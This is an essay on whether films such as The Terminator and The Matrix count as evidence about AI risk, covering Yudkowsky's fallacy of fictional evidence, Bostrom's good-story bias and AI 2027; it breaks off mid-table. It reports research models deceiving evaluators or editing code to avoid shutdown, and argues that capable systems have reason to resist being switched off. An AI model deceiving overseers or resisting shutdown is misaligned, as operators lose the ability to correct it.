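# Reasoning from fiction about AI, and whether robot-uprising films make AI risk harder to take seriously

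## Why films come up when AI risk is discussed

When people warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, their listeners often respond by mentioning a film. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, describes this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He reports that when he raises the subject, the first response is more often than not a remark about the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or the robots of Isaac Asimov, whose science-fiction stories gave robots built-in laws against harming humans. Yudkowsky replies "Well, no, not exactly", and adds that he tries to avoid generalizing from fictional evidence, which means drawing conclusions about the real world from invented events. Some listeners then laugh and drop the comparison, while others defend it.

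"More than half" is one man's recollection, and he gives no tally. But it is easy to find other discussions of AI risk that bring up films. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, cites a *Wired* story about Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher who left Google so that he could warn more openly about the technology. The story opens with the rapper Snoop Dogg, who has heard of Hinton's warning and wonders aloud whether he is living in a movie. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a *Q&A* (2026) on how people might lose control of AI. The interviewer began by supposing that readers would picture a robot uprising or a scene from a film.

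Comparing warnings about AI to films raises two questions. The first is whether a story can be evidence about what AI will do. The second is whether films about robot uprisings make people dismiss the warnings, fear AI more than they should, or listen more readily. Both answers depend on what the warnings claim and what happens in the films.

### The worry in two steps

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The worry is that AI may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals. In the extreme case, it would become a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The danger requires both power and the wrong goals, because a powerful AI that pursued human goals would use its power to help people, and the operators of a weak AI with the wrong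 goals could switch it off. If an AI is both powerful and wrongly directed, people may discover the mistake too late to correct it.

The second step does not require hatred. In *Domination*, Butterick retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI with the task of making paperclips consumes all the material on the planet to make more of them. Butterick points out that an AI needs no evil sentience to do this, and that people could bring it about more easily than they could create a malignant machine, because all it takes is an incomplete description of what they wanted.

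Policy documents often use the phrase "loss of control". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines this as a hypothetical state in which a system has gone so far beyond its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results. Other definitions differ, some considerably. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts, links such scenarios to particular abilities, including evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its summary of the report that regaining control could be expensive.

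Humans could lose control of AI without anything that looks like a war. When an interviewer asked what loss of control amounts to in 2026, a researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology described a gradual erosion of human oversight. The researcher's examples were models in research settings that deceive their evaluators or modify code to avoid a shutdown.

### What happens in the films

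In the backstory of *The Terminator* (1984), directed by James Cameron, an American defence network called Skynet becomes intelligent, judges all humans to be a threat and starts a nuclear war, after which its machines round up the survivors. The main plot is a chase that begins when Skynet sends a cyborg assassin, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, from 2029 to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to the leader of the human resistance.

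*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains how the war starts. Skynet takes over strategic defence decisions in August 1997 and becomes self-aware on August 29. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it responds by launching missiles at Russia because it expects Russia to strike back at the United States. The action plot follows two machines that arrive in Los Angeles in 1995, one to kill the future resistance leader while he is a boy and the other to protect him.

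*The Matrix* (1999) takes place long after humanity lost a war against its intelligent machines, which grow people for their bioelectric energy and keep their minds in a simulated world. Its action plot follows Neo, a hacker who escapes the simulation and joins the rebels fighting the programs that police it.

The disaster in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) is confined to one spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. HAL 9000, the computer that runs the ship, reports a fault that the astronauts cannot find. It learns by lip-reading that they may disconnect it, and kills all but one of the crew. The survivor forces his way back aboard and shuts it down. The film leaves HAL's motive unclear, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name attributes HAL's behavior to a conflict between its duty to report information accurately and its orders to hide the mission's purpose.

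In both *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, the audience learns about the AI catastrophe largely from a character's explanation, while most of what they see is pursuit and combat. This affects what people remember. In *The case for Terminator analogies*, a post in his newsletter Slow Boring, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2022) writes that he has seen the first two *Terminator* films dozens of times and knows how large a part the AI problem plays in them. He suspects that people who saw them once, twenty years ago, remember a time-travelling android who gets into fights. Two people can therefore agree that AI risk is "like *The Terminator*" when only one of them is thinking of Skynet and the other is thinking of the android.

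### Why the mind reaches for a film

Drezner wrote his essay in answer to the cryptographer Matthew Green, who had complained that the AI safety community seemed to consist of people with manageable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Drezner's explanation is that experts and ordinary citizens alike turn to fiction because they have few real precedents, and he was surprised only that they don't bring up *The Terminator* more often. Few events in human history resemble the end of the world, and fewer still were caused by a new technology. The best real comparison he had found was gain-of-function research, in which biologists give pathogens new abilities to study them. Even Ian Hogarth, who co-writes an annual survey of the AI field, drew on *Jurassic Park* when he warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to build "God-like AI".

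His account uses terms from the psychology of judgement. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick answer without weighing all the evidence. For example, a visitor to an unfamiliar town picks the busier of two restaurants, assuming that the locals know which is better. A bias is a consistent error in one direction. A visitor who always follows the crowd will overrate restaurants next to railway stations, which fill up whatever the food is like.

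Availability is the tendency to judge an event more likely when an example comes easily to mind. After a week of news about a plane crash, flying feels more dangerous, although the next flight is as safe as it was before. Films can have this effect even though their events never happened. Yudkowsky observes that people who had watched the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, so they plainly did not take the story for a prophecy. In his words, the film "is not believed, but it is available", so the same people may answer a question about very intelligent machines by asking whether that didn't lead to nuclear war, much as they might cite a historical case.

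In priming, an earlier cue makes an idea more accessible, so it may influence a later judgement. Someone who has just heard a friend describe a burglary is quicker to take a creaking stair for an intruder. Yudkowsky reasons that if a glimpse of a single word can shift people's estimates, a two-hour film might do much more. He is extrapolating from laboratory cues and cites no measurement of any film's effect on its viewers.

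A frame is the way a question is posed, and it determines which answers and considerations seem relevant. A parent who asks a child whether she wants her bath before or after the story leaves out the option of no bath. Yudkowsky says journalists do the same when they ask him whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy, because the question leaves out futures that resemble no film. He adds that *The Matrix* draws attention to who will win a struggle between humans and machines, and away from the many different kinds of mind an AI might have. Drezner, crediting the scholars Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, similarly writes that fictional tropes frame a conversation and prime its audience to interpret events in a particular way.

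### Four views of what the films do

This explains why a film comes to mind, but not what happens when someone who knows the films later hears a serious warning about AI. There are four positions on that question.

The trivialization charge is that robot-uprising films make warnings about AI sound like fantasy, so people dismiss them. The journalist Kelsey Piper made it in 2021 on the podcast *The Weeds*, after Yglesias told her that he loved the film and asked whether the danger was real. Piper said that science fiction had "sort of damaged" work on AI risk, because people who imagine robots growing to loathe humanity and arriving with guns will naturally find the idea ridiculous. The blogger skluug (2022) starts from this conversation in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*. If Piper is right, people who know the films should find a warning less credible than similar people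 who don't, and the gap should be wider when the scenario described is more like a film. The usual explanation for such an effect is the absurdity heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a claim improbable because it seems strange.

The exaggeration charge is that the same films make people fear AI more than the evidence warrants. Jerry Kaplan, who taught at Stanford University, comes close to making it in *AI's PR Problem* (Kaplan, 2017). He opens with *Westworld*, a television series in which artificial humans rise up against their creators, and argues that machines only do what people built them to do and that "there is no 'they'" to come for anyone. But he blames the name "artificial intelligence" and unchallenged press reports about killer robots more than drama, so he gives more support to the claim that people worry too much than to the claim that films are the reason. If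 the charge is right, viewers will respond to a warning with more alarm than non-viewers, and with more than the facts justify. Researchers can compare the two groups directly, but to judge whether the alarm is excessive they need a standard for how much is justified, and that depends on whether the two-step worry is sound.

Skluug, a pseudonymous writer who disclaims any relevant expertise, holds the preparation claim, which is that familiar films help people grasp the danger and so take warnings seriously. Skluug would have answered Yglesias's question with "Yes. That is for real", except for the time travel. On this view, someone who remembers Skynet already has a picture of a machine that outmatches its makers and works against them, and needs less persuading that such a thing is conceivable. Like the exaggeration claim, the preparation claim predicts that viewers will be more concerned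 than non-viewers, so a survey finding only greater concern would not show which claim is right. Asking viewers what concerns them would help, as would checking whether they can explain why a capable system might act against its operators or can only describe an armed robot.

The remaining possibility, the null view, is that films hardly matter. People mention *The Terminator* because it is a convenient reference, but they make up their minds on other grounds, such as the news, their own experience with AI or their trust in the speaker. If so, viewers and non-viewers should react to a warning in much the same way, once researchers control for differences in age or in taste for science fiction. On this view, Yudkowsky's listeners would have been just as doubtful if Cameron had never made the film, though they would have worded their doubts differently. Ridicule can arise without a film. Butterick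 recalls a friend calling him a "religious zealot" in a conversation about chatbots.

These positions can overlap. A person might find AI more frightening because of a film and still be embarrassed to say so at work. Different audiences may also react differently, as participants pointed out in *followup on terminator*, a discussion of skluug's post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One thought that machine-learning engineers and policy staff, whose jobs favour practical and well-grounded interests, would respond better to "no, not like Terminator". Another replied that the right message depends on the audience and the reaction the speaker wants, since large public spending on AI safety would need support from voters, who may not share engineers' tastes. If a film puts off engineers and wins over voters, researchers who average the two groups could find no effect and wrongly conclude that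 the film influenced neither.

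## The fallacy of treating fiction as evidence

In the 2000s, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that a film gives people little or no reason to change their estimate of AI risk, but that these estimates may shift anyway. Whether a film gives such a reason is a more basic question than whether it makes audiences dismiss the risk or worry about it. Some of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's arguments are much stronger than others.

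### Good-story bias

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) surveys the ways in which humanity could die out or permanently lose most of its potential. In one paragraph, Bostrom asks readers to suppose that television, films and novels shape their sense of which futures are realistic. If so, people will overrate scenarios that make good stories, because these feel familiar, and underrate dull ones. He named this good-story bias. His example is a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct and has no successor. This may be much more probable than heroes fighting off robot warriors, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch", so few people have seen such a film and many would call the scenario far-fetched.

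Bostrom proposes correcting for this bias by raising the probability of boring scenarios and lowering that of exciting ones. This need not make the future look safer. Suppose someone gives 6% to a long war against robots and 1% to a sudden extinction that nobody has time to resist. After the correction, she might give 3% to the war and 6% to the sudden extinction, raising her total for the two from 7% to 9%. Bostrom claims only that the correction would shift probability towards risks that are hard to turn into appealing stories, and that it might increase the total.

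His own AI scenario would make a poor action film because it involves no fighting and no malice. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Bostrom's argument depends on a premise he asks readers to "suppose", and he does not measure how far films shape anyone's expectations. He describes research on risk perception as "active but rather messy". One study he cites found that the public overestimates many common health risks, while another found the data consistent with rational estimates. He warns that even firm evidence of bias about personal risks might not carry over to the extinction of humanity. Good-story bias is therefore a reason to distrust a feeling of familiarity, but nobody can use it to calculate how much to correct.

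### The talk and the essay

Yudkowsky turned a similar suspicion into a named fallacy. According to LessWrong, a discussion site about human reasoning, he coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk. The evidence for that date is thin, because one user created the site's entry on the fallacy in 2009 and another added the mention of the talk only in November 2021. Yudkowsky's Read the Sequences essay, published in October 2007, contains the full argument.

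The LessWrong entry defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions from statements that someone "invented and selected" to write fiction. Invention and selection are separate problems. Nobody observed the events, since the author invented them, and the author's selection would make them a skewed sample even if each one could happen. A nature documentary has only the selection problem. Its lions really did catch the zebra, but the editor cut the many hunts in which the zebra got away.

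Treating fiction as evidence is a mistake about how much weight to give a piece of information, rather than a fallacy in the logician's sense, where the conclusion doesn't follow because of the argument's form. A person can make this mistake without believing the story. Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that nobody claims the film is true, and most of his essay is about how a story can mislead people who know it is fiction.

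He accepts Bostrom's point about drama but thinks it does not go far enough. Even a reader who corrected for every distortion that storytelling introduces would not have a forecast, because a story follows a single line of events. He writes a parody in which a hero boards an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% probability and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45% probability. The passage is unreadable as fiction. A novelist can make a character ignorant but still has to decide what happens.

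One commenter on the Read the Sequences essay had tried to write a story using the dice rules of a role-playing game, and said that chance made the plot more surprising but no more realistic. Yudkowsky answered that he was not complaining about how authors choose events. An analyst must be able to say that the stock market has a 60% chance of rising and a 40% chance of falling, whereas a storyteller who rolls a die still has to report one result. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's own posts rarely contain probability distributions either. That is partly fair, but an essayist can write "probably", or describe two outcomes and decline to choose between them. The argument shows that a story is not a forecast, but it does not show that the events in the story are unlikely. A viewer who treats a film as one possibility among many already allows for the uncertainty that the film leaves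 out.

### How much evidence a detailed scenario needs

Yudkowsky's next argument is about where a hypothesis comes from. He says that someone who asks whether AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has jumped to a "100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence that would make it worth considering. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis, and a 100-bit proposition needs about a hundred doublings to become as likely as not.

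Finding an address works similarly. Finding one home among about a million takes about 20 bits of information, because twenty halvings reduce a million to one. A courier who knows the street and the block may have narrowed the search to four doors, which completes 18 of the 20 halvings. A courier who began by picking a door at random and arguing about whether it was the right one would have skipped nearly all the work of narrowing the search.

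For the capsules, the starting odds are 1 to 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 to 1,270,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000. Each bit of evidence doubles the first number relative to the second. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*), so odds of 1 to 4 mean a probability of one fifth.

| Bits of evidence | Odds for the hypothesis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2<sup>100</sup> | practically zero |
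| 90 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 103 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 108 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

After 98 bits of evidence, the capsules are a serious possibility, at 20%. Five more bits multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability to 89%. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to single out the hypothesis from all the others, and comparatively little to confirm it. Someone who starts by asking "*The Matrix*: yes or no?" acts as if evidence had already singled out the hypothesis, when a scriptwriter chose it because it suited a film.

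The number 100 is an illustration, since nobody has counted the possible futures and they are not equally likely to begin with. The size of the penalty also depends on how much detail the speaker asserts. Capsules, a simulated city and people grown for their bioelectric energy are a great many details, and each adds to the bits of evidence needed. The claim that an AI might become more powerful than people and pursue a different goal covers an enormous range of futures, so it needs far less evidence to be worth considering. The calculation therefore counts heavily against expecting the events of *The Matrix* and hardly at all against this two-step worry. It applies just as much to detailed scenarios by safety researchers, who have to support their details in some other way.

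### What the existence of a film can show

The calculation assumes that the film itself supplies none of the missing bits. A likelihood ratio is a way to check this. It measures how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the observation is that a studio made a film about an AI that attacks humanity:

likelihood ratio = P(film made | risk real) / P(film made | risk not real)

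The vertical bar means "given that". Updating a belief means multiplying the prior odds by this ratio. Audiences enjoy chases and killer machines whether advanced AI will be dangerous or harmless, so a studio would very probably have made such a film in either case. If the probability is 0.9 in both cases, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the odds don't change. Someone who put the risk at 10% before learning that *The Terminator* exists should still put it at 10% afterwards.

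The figures are made up, but any two equal probabilities give a ratio of 1, or zero bits of evidence. The ratio differs from 1 only if the danger made the film more or less likely. For example, engineers who had seen alarming test results might have written the script, and without those results the film might have had only a 0.6 chance of existing. The ratio would then be 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and a prior of 10% would rise to about 14%. The extra information would come from the engineers, though, and a memo from them would convey it better than the film.

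The ratio for a real film is probably close to 1, though unlikely to be exactly 1, because scriptwriters read the news and sometimes talk to scientists. A film with a ratio of 1 is no evidence against the risk either, so a listener who lowers her estimate because the warning resembles a film is also mistakenly treating fiction as evidence.

### How a story steers people who don't believe it

Yudkowsky's remaining arguments are about psychology, and one of them concerns framing. He says that starting a discussion of AI by refuting *The Terminator* is like starting a debate on gun control by introducing one speaker as a "shooting freak". In his view, whoever controls the terms of a debate nearly controls its outcome. When people begin from a war between humans and machines, they do not ask how the outcome might depend on how the first systems were built, or whether anyone is working on the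 problem.

This is a good reason to choose an opening carefully, but it isn't specific to fiction. Opening with Hiroshima, a real event, would also push the conversation towards weapons and war. A skewed frame is also easier to correct than a false belief. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's example of a loaded question, whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, can simply be answered "No".

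Yudkowsky points out that a film can come to mind easily without being believed, so people can treat it as evidence without noticing. When they cite Skynet's nuclear war as a precedent, he thinks they sound as though it had really happened somewhere far away, like Alpha Centauri. He suggests that people form categories from fictional examples as they do from real ones. Someone who sees three zebras expects the next striped horse to resemble them. In the same way, someone who sees three Borg, the half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, expects anyone with a computer link in the brain to be cold and to walk with heavy mechanical steps, though no observations support this.

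The research he had gathered on availability supports part of this. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, describes a 1978 study in which people judged that accidents and disease kill equally many people, though disease killed about sixteen times as many. A 1979 follow-up counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that readers' errors closely matched the papers' selection, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. But the newspapers reported real deaths, and a correlation does not show that the reporting caused the errors. Laboratory work on learning from fiction bears on whether invented events distort judgement in the same way.

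The charge Yudkowsky considers most serious is that borrowed stories stop people from using their own imaginations. He quotes George Orwell on ready-made phrases that rush in and replace a writer's own thinking, and says that remembered fictions do the same. This is a convincing description of lazy conversation, but his own experience counts against it as a general rule. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls how he arrived at the idea of an optimization process, meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He generalized from human intelligence, natural selection and "my fictional plot device". The story that helped him form the concept was his own, which may matter, and he used it to work out what a word should cover, not to estimate what would happen. A commenter on his essay made a related point about other people's stories, saying that those who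 read no science fiction tend to picture the future as the present with jetpacks, because they have never encountered a hundred different versions of it.

### Neighbouring mistakes

Yudkowsky describes a different error, arguing from imaginary evidence, in which a person treats his own untested prediction as evidence instead of borrowing an event from someone else's story. His example is a person who promises a pot of gold to anyone who reaches the rainbow's end, and then cites the gold as proof that he was right. An enthusiast makes the same error when he says that a superintelligence would surely treat people kindly if anyone built one, and that this shows how safe the technology is.

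People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate a detailed story as more likely than one part of it. The standard demonstration, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, concerns Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who took part in anti-nuclear protests. Yudkowsky reports that 89% of 88 undergraduates ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". This ranking must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general, P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

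When Yudkowsky cited the conjunction fallacy in a 2009 talk, a reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) called it a ridiculous example because plausible does not mean probable. People may be saying which description is more coherent. The objection has some force against the Linda question, but Tversky and Kahneman ran another experiment that avoids it. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled twenty times, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence came up. Two of the options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The second is the first with a green roll in front, so it cannot appear unless the first appears too. At any given point in the rolls, the longer sequence has a 4/729 chance and the shorter one 2/243, so the longer one is a third less likely. Even so, 65% of 125 students bet on the longer one, presumably because it contains more green and so looks more like the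 die. Since the prize depended on the sequence coming up, the students had reason to judge how likely it was rather than how coherent it seemed.

Professionals make this mistake too. At a congress on forecasting, one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow, and gave significantly higher figures. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, much as good scriptwriters provide reasons for the events in their plots. In Skynet's story, each step from self-awareness to nuclear war likewise makes the next easier to believe, even though it makes the whole story less probable.

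A film can therefore lead someone into both errors, but each can occur without the other. A person who knows that the whole Skynet story is less likely than any one of its parts may still treat it as a precedent, and an analyst who has never seen a film can overestimate the likelihood of her own detailed forecast.

The conjunction fallacy also has a counterpart that bears on extinction. Yudkowsky notes that people overestimate the chance that several likely things will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will. Seven independent events with a 90% chance each will all occur only 48% of the time. If seven independent dangers have a 10% chance each, at least one will occur 52% of the time. A list of possible dangers would make a dull film, but the total risk is the chance that at least one of them occurs. In 2005, the security expert Bruce Schneier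 made a similar practical complaint that the American government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

### Using a story only as an illustration

Yudkowsky's arguments support the rule that a story should not be used as evidence, but they don't forbid anyone to mention a film. Some readers thought he meant that they did. The January 2008 blog post *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* passed on a complaint from Jim Fehlinger, a reader of the blog, that "hard-core futurists" had begun to dismiss all science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. Yudkowsky had encouraged that reading by asking "why invite the vampire into your house?" about films and their effect on judgement.

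A commenter on the Read the Sequences essay asked whether he could still use a novel as an example if he presented it as one way that things could go, not as something that had happened. The novel was about an AI whose moral programming breaks down in conditions its designer had not foreseen. Someone replied that he could, outside strictly academic writing, if he labelled it as fiction and also gave real evidence. Another commenter, who was writing a paper on self-replicating killing machines in space, had decided to credit the novelist who invented the idea and then move on. He worried that a vivid example would raise readers' estimates of the risk even as it helped them to understand it. A later participant compared references to films with lossy compression, which shrinks a photograph's file size by throwing away detail. "You saw *Matrix*?" conveys the idea of a simulated world in a few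 seconds, but each listener fills in the lost detail differently.

One way to tell whether a story is an illustration or evidence is to remove it and see whether the argument still holds. Another commenter discussed Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. People risk harm whenever they eat ice cream or climb a rock face, so a robot that obeyed the rule literally would have to lock everyone in a padded cell. This argument depends on the wording of the rule, and it would be just as good if the rule had come from a company's safety manual. But "Robots will turn on us, as they did in *The Terminator*" gives no reason for its conclusion once the film is removed.

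### A novelist's traveller and a television agent

Yudkowsky describes making this mistake himself, in a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would greatly increase intelligence. Someone remarked that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did not seem to think it would. They cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, who is the most technologically advanced of its time travellers but not especially powerful. Yudkowsky answered indignantly, "But Tunç lost most of his hardware! He was crippled!" Then he caught himself, because Tunç is fictional and never had any hardware.

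The slip is less clear-cut than Yudkowsky makes it, as a commenter pointed out years later. The remark was about what Vinge thinks, so the details of the novel do matter. If Vinge had written a fully equipped Tunç who was still unimpressive, readers could have inferred that he doubted the technology. But Vinge took the hardware away, so a weak Tunç is about as likely from an author with high hopes for brain–computer links as from a sceptic, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Yudkowsky's reply was sound as an answer about Vinge and became the fallacy only when he treated it as an answer about brains and computers. Using the novel as evidence about the technology requires inferring Vinge's opinion from his plot and then deciding how much weight to give it, and the evidence weakens at both steps. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that an author's choice deserves "an appropriate weight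 of evidence".

A case from outside technology involves Antonin Scalia, then a justice of the United States Supreme Court. In June 2007 he attended a conference in Ottawa on national security and counter-terrorism law, as Harper's reported in *Nino Scalia* (2007). Colin Freeze of the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*, whom In These Times quotes at length, reported that during a panel on torture a Canadian judge said he was thankful that security agencies did not go by the motto "What would Jack Bauer do?" Bauer, the hero of the American television series *24*, is an agent who uses rough interrogation to stop terrorists. In the second season he saves Los Angeles from a nuclear bomb. Scalia defended Bauer, saying he had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, and asked his fellow judges, "Are you going to convict Jack Bauer?" He did not think any jury would. *Scalia and Torture* (2007)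 quotes him as saying that the real question was "whether we believe in these absolutes".

That post replied that Jack Bauer does not exist. This is true, but it does not answer everything Scalia said. His question about absolutes is a thought experiment, and he could have asked it about an unnamed officer instead of Bauer. Lawyers often use invented cases to find out whether a rule has exceptions. If a judge would acquit an agent who had certainly saved a city by torturing someone, she does not hold that the ban on torture is absolute, even though the agent is imaginary.

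"Jack Bauer saved Los Angeles" fails the same test if Scalia meant it as a reason to give real agents more latitude. The writers of *24* decided that Bauer's methods would work. They also decided that the bomb was real and that the prisoner knew where it was, which a real interrogator seldom knows for certain. A thriller would show its hero succeeding whether or not harsh interrogation works in real life, so his success is not evidence that it does. Scalia seems to have moved between the two uses. In the part of the newspaper report that appears in *Scalia* (2007), he discusses a real terrorist who goes free after complaining of abuse. Even then, he said, stopping the plot would have meant that "in Los Angeles everyone is safe", which gave a real suspect's case the city and outcome of a television plot. During a break he praised a scene in which Bauer breaks a prisoner by staging the killing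 of the man's family, as though it showed how well psychological pressure works.

Scalia brought up Bauer again in a BBC interview in early 2008. *How Hollywood Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the (Ticking) Bomb* (Harper's, 2008) cited both occasions as evidence that a television programme was having an unprecedented influence on legal policy. They show that a senior judge found the programme useful in an argument, but he may already have believed that agents need latitude in a crisis, so they do not show that it changed his mind.

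## When a story can inform a forecast

A story that supplies no evidence can still help someone make a forecast. In the 1964 film *Fail Safe*, American bombers attack the Soviet Union by accident, despite controls meant to prevent it. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) uses the film to answer the objection that invented events can't teach anyone about real ones. People who want to know how a plan might go wrong can't wait for it to happen, so they imagine a failure that is consistent with the plan and then revise the plan. If the filmmakers had described the real controls accurately, viewers would have had reason to think nuclear war more likely than they had previously thought.

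Currie and colleagues report wide agreement that the film's route to war depends on factual mistakes about the procedures. But because the filmmakers described a particular sequence of failures, anyone who knew the procedures could check it against them. The evidence about nuclear war comes from the procedures. The film itself adds hardly any, but it gives people a reason to examine them.

### What philosophers think fiction can teach

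Readers often say that they learned something from a novel, and they mean more than that they changed their minds. The philosopher Catherine Elgin asks how this is possible when novels are not literally true and do not claim to be. As Briesen (2021) explains in *Elgin on Science, Art and Understanding*, Elgin's answer is that people want to understand a subject as well as to collect true beliefs about it. On her account, a person who understands a subject holds a set of commitments that fit together and knows how to reason with them. Some of those commitments can be false. For example, a student who pictures gas molecules as tiny balls that never attract one another has a false picture, but can use it to work out why a sealed can bursts in a fire.

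Elgin thinks art contributes to understanding through exemplification, in which an object draws attention to a property it has. A tailor's swatch exemplifies the colour and weave of a cloth, but not the size of the roll. *Understanding* (Elgin, 1993) uses Jackson Pollock's *Number One* as its example from art, since the painting exemplifies the viscosity of paint. It also describes literary fictions as "aesthetic thought experiments".

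In Clarke's novel *2001*, the computer HAL has instructions to report accurately and to keep the mission's purpose secret, which are each reasonable but dangerous in combination. A reader who knows the story may think to look for conflicting instructions in a real system, which someone checking the instructions one at a time would miss.

According to Briesen, Elgin defends fiction but accepts that art does not help people acquire true beliefs about the world, so her view does not support expecting a war with machines because a film showed one. Briesen also doubts that her arguments identify anything that only art can do. People can learn about Renaissance life from Bruegel's paintings, but they might learn the same things from a diary of the time. Likewise, an engineer could explain HAL's conflicting orders in a one-page memo, which would be easier to check than the film, though fewer people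 would remember it.

Gregory Currie, the first author of *Learning from Fiction*, is largely sceptical about learning from fiction. In *Book Symposium*, where he introduces his 2020 book on imagination and knowledge, he grants that fiction can sometimes give people reasonable beliefs and even knowledge, but he argues that the comparison with thought experiments "breaks down under pressure". *Learning from Fiction* gives the main reasons. A good thought experiment isolates one precisely described problem and leaves out subplots and irrelevant detail. Novelists and filmmakers add surprising events and vivid characters to arouse emotion, which makes it harder for the audience to judge whether the events are plausible. They can also make an opinion attractive by giving it to a likeable character. In *Terminator 2*, for example, viewers may come to trust the protective machine because they like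 it, but liking it gives them no evidence about whether engineers can build a trustworthy one.

In *Learning from Fiction?*, Boyd replies that Currie holds fiction to a standard of reliability that science does not meet either, since scientists make bold guesses that later discoveries may overturn. This is a good defence of imagination as a source of ideas, but a weaker defence of fiction as a source of conclusions, because scientists go on to test their guesses and novelists don't have to.

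Some philosophers who doubt that literature gives knowledge still accept that it can suggest hypotheses. Vidmar, in *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction*, argues that this concedes too little, but suggesting hypotheses is enough to make a story useful in forecasting. If a forecaster has never considered that an AI might resist being switched off, a film can bring the possibility to her attention, though she still has to find out how likely it is.

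### Four conditions

These arguments suggest four conditions under which a story helps with a forecast:

- The author states the assumptions, so that readers who reject one know which later events to disregard.
- Someone can argue for each step without mentioning the story.
- The author considers other ways that events could go, because a single plot says nothing about how likely its rivals are.
- The story includes claims that people can check, preferably before the final disaster.

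*Terminator 2* does badly on the first condition, because the filmmakers never explain why a defence network would become self-aware. It does better on the second. Skynet fights back when its operators try to shut it down, and there is an argument for this that doesn't depend on the film. A system that is switched off cannot finish its task, so a capable system with almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off. An analyst could also examine the logic of Skynet's decision to provoke a Russian counterattack by studying Russian nuclear doctrine. But no such argument connects becoming self-aware with judging all humans to be a threat. The filmmakers also pay little attention to alternatives, such as a network whose operators notice the problem during testing.

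*Terminator 2* makes a checkable claim, that a nuclear war would begin on August 29, 1997, and the date passed without one. Nobody learned anything about AI from the failed prediction, because the scriptwriters had not derived the date from a theory of how AI would progress. If a forecaster had predicted the same date from a trend in computing power, the failure would have been a reason to re-examine the trend.

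### *AI 2027* as a story and as a forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a narrative with invented characters and companies. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and co-author Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. In the story, a company called OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. Each model helps build the next, and during 2027 the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence. The story has one ending in which the companies keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone, and another in which they slow down and people keep control.

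When they launched *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland called it a story, said they were highly uncertain, and hoped it would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare. Lifland defends its level of detail in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He accepts that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but thinks it is worth working events out in detail and proposing specific hypotheses, even when a particular one is unlikely. Specific hypotheses give readers something definite to dispute and, later, to check.

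*AI 2027* meets the first two conditions fairly well. It comes with a published quantitative model of how fast AI might improve, and its central step, from better coding to faster research, can be judged without reference to the fictional company OpenBrain. It does less well on alternatives. The two endings explore different human decisions, but both follow the same rapid progress, so a reader who doubts the speed has to look outside the story for other possibilities.

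In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, early 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo tested the fourth condition by comparing their predictions for 2025 with what had happened.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
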